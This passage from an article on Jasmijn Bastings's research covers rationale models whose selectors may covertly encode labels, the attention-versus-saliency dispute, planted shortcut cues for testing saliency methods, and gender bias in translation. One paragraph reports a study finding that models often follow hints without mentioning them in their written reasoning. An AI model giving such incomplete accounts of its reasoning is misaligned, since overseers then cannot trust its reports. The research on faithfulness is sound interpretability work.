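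Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for such signals in the HardKuma model. They trained another classifier to guess the model's decision from the pattern of selected positions, without any of the words. It was right 62.8% of the time on film reviews with two classes, where chance is 50%, and 42.4% of the time on news articles with four topics, where chance is 25%. They stress that this doesn't prove the model used the pattern. The reason could be harmless, for example if positive and negative reviews differ in how many opinion words they contain, but nothing in the design rules out the harmful one.

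Bastings raised this problem too. In her thesis chapter on HardKuma, she noted that the selector could signal a class by always leaving out a certain word. She hadn't observed this but considered it "difficult to rule out".

Degenerate rationales can look normal. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector that first decides whether a review is positive and then passes on the three words that best support its decision. A reader would find those words convincing, but the selector made the real decision, and it is as opaque as any other network.

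They also retrained the HardKuma model on film reviews and replaced single words with others of similar meaning, such as "great" with "big" in "great leaps". Even when the prediction stayed the same, about a third of the replacements changed the rationale, compared with 23% for the older method. Over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 right, about what they would get by guessing. These results are good evidence that the selector is hard to predict, but weaker evidence of a hidden code, because a sentence can contain several sets of words that each support the same answer.

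### Replies and later work

The main defence of rationale models is that words outside the rationale cannot contribute to the classifier's prediction. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) calls this "certification of exclusion" and presents it as the design's unique advantage. The guarantee holds only for the classifier. The selector still reads the whole text, so a word it leaves out can affect which other words it passes on.

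Yu and colleagues proposed training a third network to predict the label from the leftover words, and training the selector to make it fail. A selector that passes on only the first or last word would then do badly, because the third network could still predict the label from the rest of the text. Zheng and colleagues reply that the selector could pass on all the relevant words and still include its code among them.

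Jacovi and Goldberg prefer the reverse order, in which the model predicts from the full text, then selects evidence for its prediction, and finally checks that the evidence alone leads to the same answer. Highlighting words then amounts only to a claim that they support the decision. Zheng and colleagues object that a model may behave arbitrarily on text with words missing, because it never trained on such text.

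Degeneration was still a practical problem in 2025. In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025), it occurred in most cases, usually as a preference for certain positions, and the researchers discarded model versions whose preferred positions differed too much between classes. Larger models didn't solve it either. According to *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), most earlier work used small recurrent networks, as Bastings did, but the same methods produce poor rationales with pre-trained language models.

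Researchers have kept parts of the approach. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) uses a distribution closely related to HardKuma to study how decisions form inside a network. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) keeps the selector, classifier and target length but passes gradients through the selection differently. The gradient problem also arises with large language models. *TEFM* (2026) looks for the smallest part of a structured record, such as a patient's data, that preserves a language model's prediction. Gradients can't pass through the language model at that stage, so a small classifier imitates it, and the result also depends on how good the imitation is.

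Today's language models can also quote passages to explain their predictions, and researchers now check whether those quotations are faithful. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), two language models made predictions about 250 clinical trials and quoted the passages they relied on. The test compares the effect of removing those passages with that of removing random passages of the same length, and checks how well the quoted passages alone preserve the prediction. When the models estimated how many patients a trial would enrol, their quotations scored 1.8 to 1.9 on these comparisons, where anything above 1 counts as faithful.

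*Lie to Me* (2026) applies the question to the reasoning that models write out before they answer. The researchers gave 12 models hints and counted how often models that followed a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. It also depended heavily on the judging method. For Qwen3.5-27B, it was 68.3% with one method and 98.9% with another.

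## What has she worked on at Google and Google DeepMind?

A rationale model must be built with a selector from the start. At Google, Bastings turned to methods for explaining existing models. In her two main papers on the subject, she and Katja Filippova examined which kind of method a developer should use and how to tell whether it works.

### Attention or saliency?

In 2019, two papers with opposite titles started a dispute about attention weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of a word's importance. They also found very different weights that led to the same prediction. For example, if a model calls a review positive whether the weight falls on "brilliant" or "performances", the weight on "brilliant" can hardly explain the prediction.

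Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first finding but not the second. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text after training, so no trained model had produced the altered weights. A prediction can also have more than one valid explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without context. When recognising diabetes patients from hospital discharge notes, this network reached an F1 score of 0.75 with the original model's weights, 0.40 with equal weights, and 0.50 with weights from a model trained to imitate the original's predictions but attend to different words. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. On some other data sets, attention made almost no difference. A news classifier scored 0.96 with or without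 it, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that such data couldn't settle the question.

Bastings and Filippova instead asked what the explanations in these experiments were for. Researchers often didn't say, but they usually wanted to show developers which input words mattered most for a prediction. The "elephant" in the paper's title is the question of why researchers use attention when saliency methods exist for exactly this purpose.

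Their main technical argument is that attention weights describe only one point in the computation. By then, the network has usually mixed information from different words. In a recurrent network, for instance, the vector for "good" in "not good" can contain information from "not", so a developer can't tell from a high weight at that position which of the two words mattered. Saliency methods usually account for the whole path from the input words to the prediction.

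One such method is gradient-times-input:

saliency(i) = ∇ᵢ f_c(x₁, …, xₙ) · xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the vector for word *i*, f_c is the model's score for class *c*, and ∇ᵢ f_c is the gradient, with one value for each number in xᵢ. If a word has the vector (1, 0.5) and the gradient is (0.6, −0.8), its gradient-times-input saliency is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. The length of the gradient (its L2 norm) is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. Bastings and Filippova call this length a measure of sensitivity, because it shows how much the score would change if the word changed. Gradient-times-input estimates how much the actual word contributed to the score.

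They also rejected the argument that attention is more convenient. Computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass through the network. Since researchers were already judging attention by comparing it with gradients, they could use the gradients instead.

Most of the dispute was about text classifiers, where attention is less important than in translation. But in 2019, Shuoyang Ding and colleagues found that even in translation, saliency methods matched source words with their translations better than attention did.

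Bastings and Filippova conceded that the role of attention inside a model is a legitimate research topic, and that attention could be a useful explanation for other readers and goals. They endorsed no particular saliency method and acknowledged that some were unreliable. With occlusion, for example, a drop in the score may only mean that the model never trained on texts with missing words. More fundamentally, they accepted that a list of word scores can't fully explain how a complex model reached its prediction.

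### Replies to the attention paper

*Is Attention Explanation?*, a review of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), gave two answers to the question in Bastings and Filippova's title. A model learns attention anyway, so it would be useful if the weights could also serve as an explanation. The dispute had also led researchers to develop new forms of attention that explain more. These are reasons to keep working on attention, but they don't show that ordinary attention weights are faithful. The review's more awkward point for Bastings and Filippova is that researchers often judged attention against saliency methods, which can be misleading too.

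Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compared the methods mathematically on a model with a single attention layer. Such a model should suit attention well, because no earlier layer has mixed the words. But the attention weights don't reflect the effect of the final layer, which can cancel a word's contribution completely, however much attention the word received. The weights are also never negative, so they can't show that a word counted against the prediction. Lopardo and colleagues sided with Bastings and Filippova, but cautioned that their results might not carry over to deeper models.

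Some researchers still use attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses it to pick out the sentences in a court case that explain a model's prediction. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes attention as contested evidence about a model's behaviour.

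*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows that attention weights can reveal little about whether language models will obey an instruction to avoid a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.012 when models obeyed and 0.011 when they failed.

### Planting a cue to test saliency methods

The 2020 paper left developers to choose among many saliency methods, which often disagree. For one film review, the gradient's L2 norm ranked "eastwood" highest, while gradient-times-input ranked it lowest. A developer who suspected that the model relied on actors' names would not know which ranking to trust.

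Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, proposed a way to test such methods. Bastings was first author and Filippova last, and they presented the paper at EMNLP in 2022. A shortcut is a simple rule that works on the training data but not in general. For example, some film review classifiers largely ignore the text if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Nobody normally knows in advance which shortcuts a model has learned, so Bastings and colleagues planted their own:

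1. Choose a type of cue, such as a single made-up word that determines the label.
2. Copy some examples from a real data set, insert the cue and set the label accordingly. Add these to the original data, which makes the training set 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the cue. The first model should get nearly everything right and the second should do no better than chance.
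5. Apply each saliency method to the first model and check whether the cue comes out on top.

They used three types of cue. The simplest was a single token (the unit of text a model processes, often a word). The second was a token that determines the label only if another special token is also present. The third was a pair of tokens whose order determines the label.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2022), a blog post about the study, Filippova and Ebert illustrate the ordered pair with the made-up words "zeroa" and "onea". "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes before "onea". "A charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its positive label. Examples with only one of the words prevent the model from relying on either word alone.

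The researchers planted each cue in three English data sets: short sentences from film reviews (SST2), full film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments, 9% of which were toxic. They trained LSTM and BERT models. Every model trained on data with a planted cue scored at least 99.7% on the texts with that cue, while the models trained without one scored 50%. Accuracy on the original test data fell by no more than 0.6 points on average, so the models had still learned the real task.

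They then compared four families of saliency methods. The first uses the gradient alone, and the second multiplies the gradient by the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradients at many steps between an empty baseline and the actual text. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. Precision is the share of cue tokens among the top-ranked tokens, using the top one for single-token cues and the top two for the others.

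These are the precision scores on the short film reviews:

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
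| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The L2 norm was almost perfect for BERT. Its precision was at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of data and cue, and never below 0.87. Some researchers had dismissed this method because its scores are always positive, so it can't distinguish words that support a prediction from words that count against it. This limitation evidently didn't matter for finding shortcuts.

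For the LSTM, the same method scored only about 0.5 on two-token cues, the score it would get by finding one of the two tokens each time. Gradient-times-input did much better on these cues, although it was among the worst methods for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has residual connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged.

Small changes in settings also made a large difference. Taking the mean of the gradient's components instead of its length more than halved the precision for BERT. One likely reason is that positive and negative components cancel out. In the earlier example, the gradient (0.6, −0.8) has a length of 1 but a mean of only −0.1. For integrated gradients on full film reviews, switching from an all-zero baseline to BERT's mask token raised precision on the single-token cue from 0.59 to 0.99. Using 1,000 steps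 instead of 100 hardly helped.

These results qualify the advice from 2020. A developer who switched from attention to gradient-times-input would have missed most of the single-token cues in BERT. The study doesn't settle the dispute about attention, because it didn't test attention weights.

### Do planted cues resemble real ones?

Shortcuts in real data tend to be ordinary words that are only partly reliable, and a model may combine them with other evidence. A method that finds "zeroa", a made-up word that always determines the label, could still miss them.

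Bastings and colleagues based the two-token cues on real examples, since the "3" in "3 out of 10" means little by itself. But they acknowledge that other shortcuts might give different results, and that they tested only two-class classification in English. Their scores also come from one training run per model. So the high precision for BERT is good evidence about simple word cues, but it doesn't show that the L2 norm is the best method in general.

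*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie, 2026) points to another limit of inserted cues. Xie studied methods that score features inside a language model instead of input words. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the methods reached 0.79 at finding a sentiment signal added to a text, but only 0.52 at finding one removed from it. The methods' scores also matched one another far better than they matched the measured effects of the features, so agreement between methods is not evidence of faithfulness.

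*UNMASK* (2026) starts from natural cues. It selects training examples that contain a suspected cue but not the label it suggests. If the model still predicts that label more often than it does without the cue, it probably relies on the cue. This avoids made-up words, but it doesn't provide a known correct ranking for grading a saliency method.

Many researchers still test explanations by removing text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), for instance, removes the highest-ranked sentences from a prompt one after another and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. This test has the same weakness as occlusion. A planted cue avoids that weakness because the model has trained on texts like those in the test.

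*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes that concern part of a formal definition of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if its scores predict the effects of changes to the input and the model's training has prepared it for those changes. Gradient methods fail the first condition, and methods that remove words fail the second.

No single test of faithfulness has become standard. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the tests are based on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary across tasks and models.

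### Tools and factual recall

Bastings helped build the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), which runs in a browser. Tenney and colleagues designed it to help developers find out why a model made a prediction, when the model performs poorly, and what happens if they change the input. For example, a developer can edit a review and immediately compare the old and new predictions. LIT displayed the disagreement over "eastwood" in the shortcut study, whose models and data are available as a LIT demo.

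She worked on the inside of language models too. Mor Geva led *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), which Bastings wrote with Geva, Filippova and Amir Globerson. They studied how a model completes a phrase such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". To trace the information, they blocked attention between selected words in a few layers at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. They found three steps:

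1. The early layers add many facts about the subject to the vector for its last token, here "Music".
2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the end of the phrase, where the model predicts the next word.
3. In later layers, attention at that position retrieves the matching fact from the subject's vector.

The team tested what happened when they cut a connection, rather than treating a high attention weight as an explanation. Bastings and Filippova had defended this kind of attention research in 2020.

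### Gender and language technology

Some of this work already dealt with both interpretability and fairness. One of the known shortcuts that motivated the 2021 study is that toxicity classifiers rely too heavily on words for people's identities. An early case study with LIT measured gender bias in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Bastings has since made gender a main subject of her research.

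She explained some of the problems in a 2023 talk for Workplace Pride, an organisation for LGBTIQ+ inclusion at work. The slides, *AI through the lens of LGBTQI+ identity* (2024), include the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which doesn't specify the doctor's gender but may be translated as "he is a doctor". Some systems offer both "he" and "she", but not "they". For "I am nonbinary", her slide shows the Spanish options "No soy binaria" (feminine) and "No soy binario" (masculine). She called such solutions inadequate.

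*MiTTenS* (Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024), which Bastings co-wrote, is a data set for measuring how often translation systems misgender people, or refer to them in a way that doesn't reflect their gender identity. It covers translation between English and 26 other languages, with handwritten passages aimed at known errors as well as synthetic and natural ones. All the dedicated translation systems and general-purpose models the team tested misgendered people, even in languages with plenty of training data.

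In 2025, Bastings co-wrote *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, a review led by Beatrice Savoldi that made the cover of the journal *Patterns*. She also advises Tilburg University researchers on translation technology for a project about gender discrimination, which includes an analysis of whether existing law can provide redress.

Her other 2025 paper on gender, *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices* (Ungless, Dev and colleagues, 2025), extends the work from translation to language models in general. It uses surveys and focus groups with trans and nonbinary participants to classify the ways a model's answers can harm them. The resulting toolkit, T3, combines this taxonomy with suggestions for evaluating models. Its main contribution is a method in which people from the affected community help decide what counts as harm, so developers don't have to rely only on their own idea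 of it.

On her homepage, Bastings calls herself "a firm believer in democratizing technology" and gives Joey NMT and LIT as examples. The page also links to her blog, Transponder. In the Workplace Pride talk, she argued that AI "won't be fair unless we make it so". But she didn't think making a system fairer always justified using it. In her slides, she criticises attempts to detect people's sexual orientation from photographs, and quotes Margaret Mitchell and Blaise Agüera y Arcas's warning that AI can automate tasks nobody should undertake.
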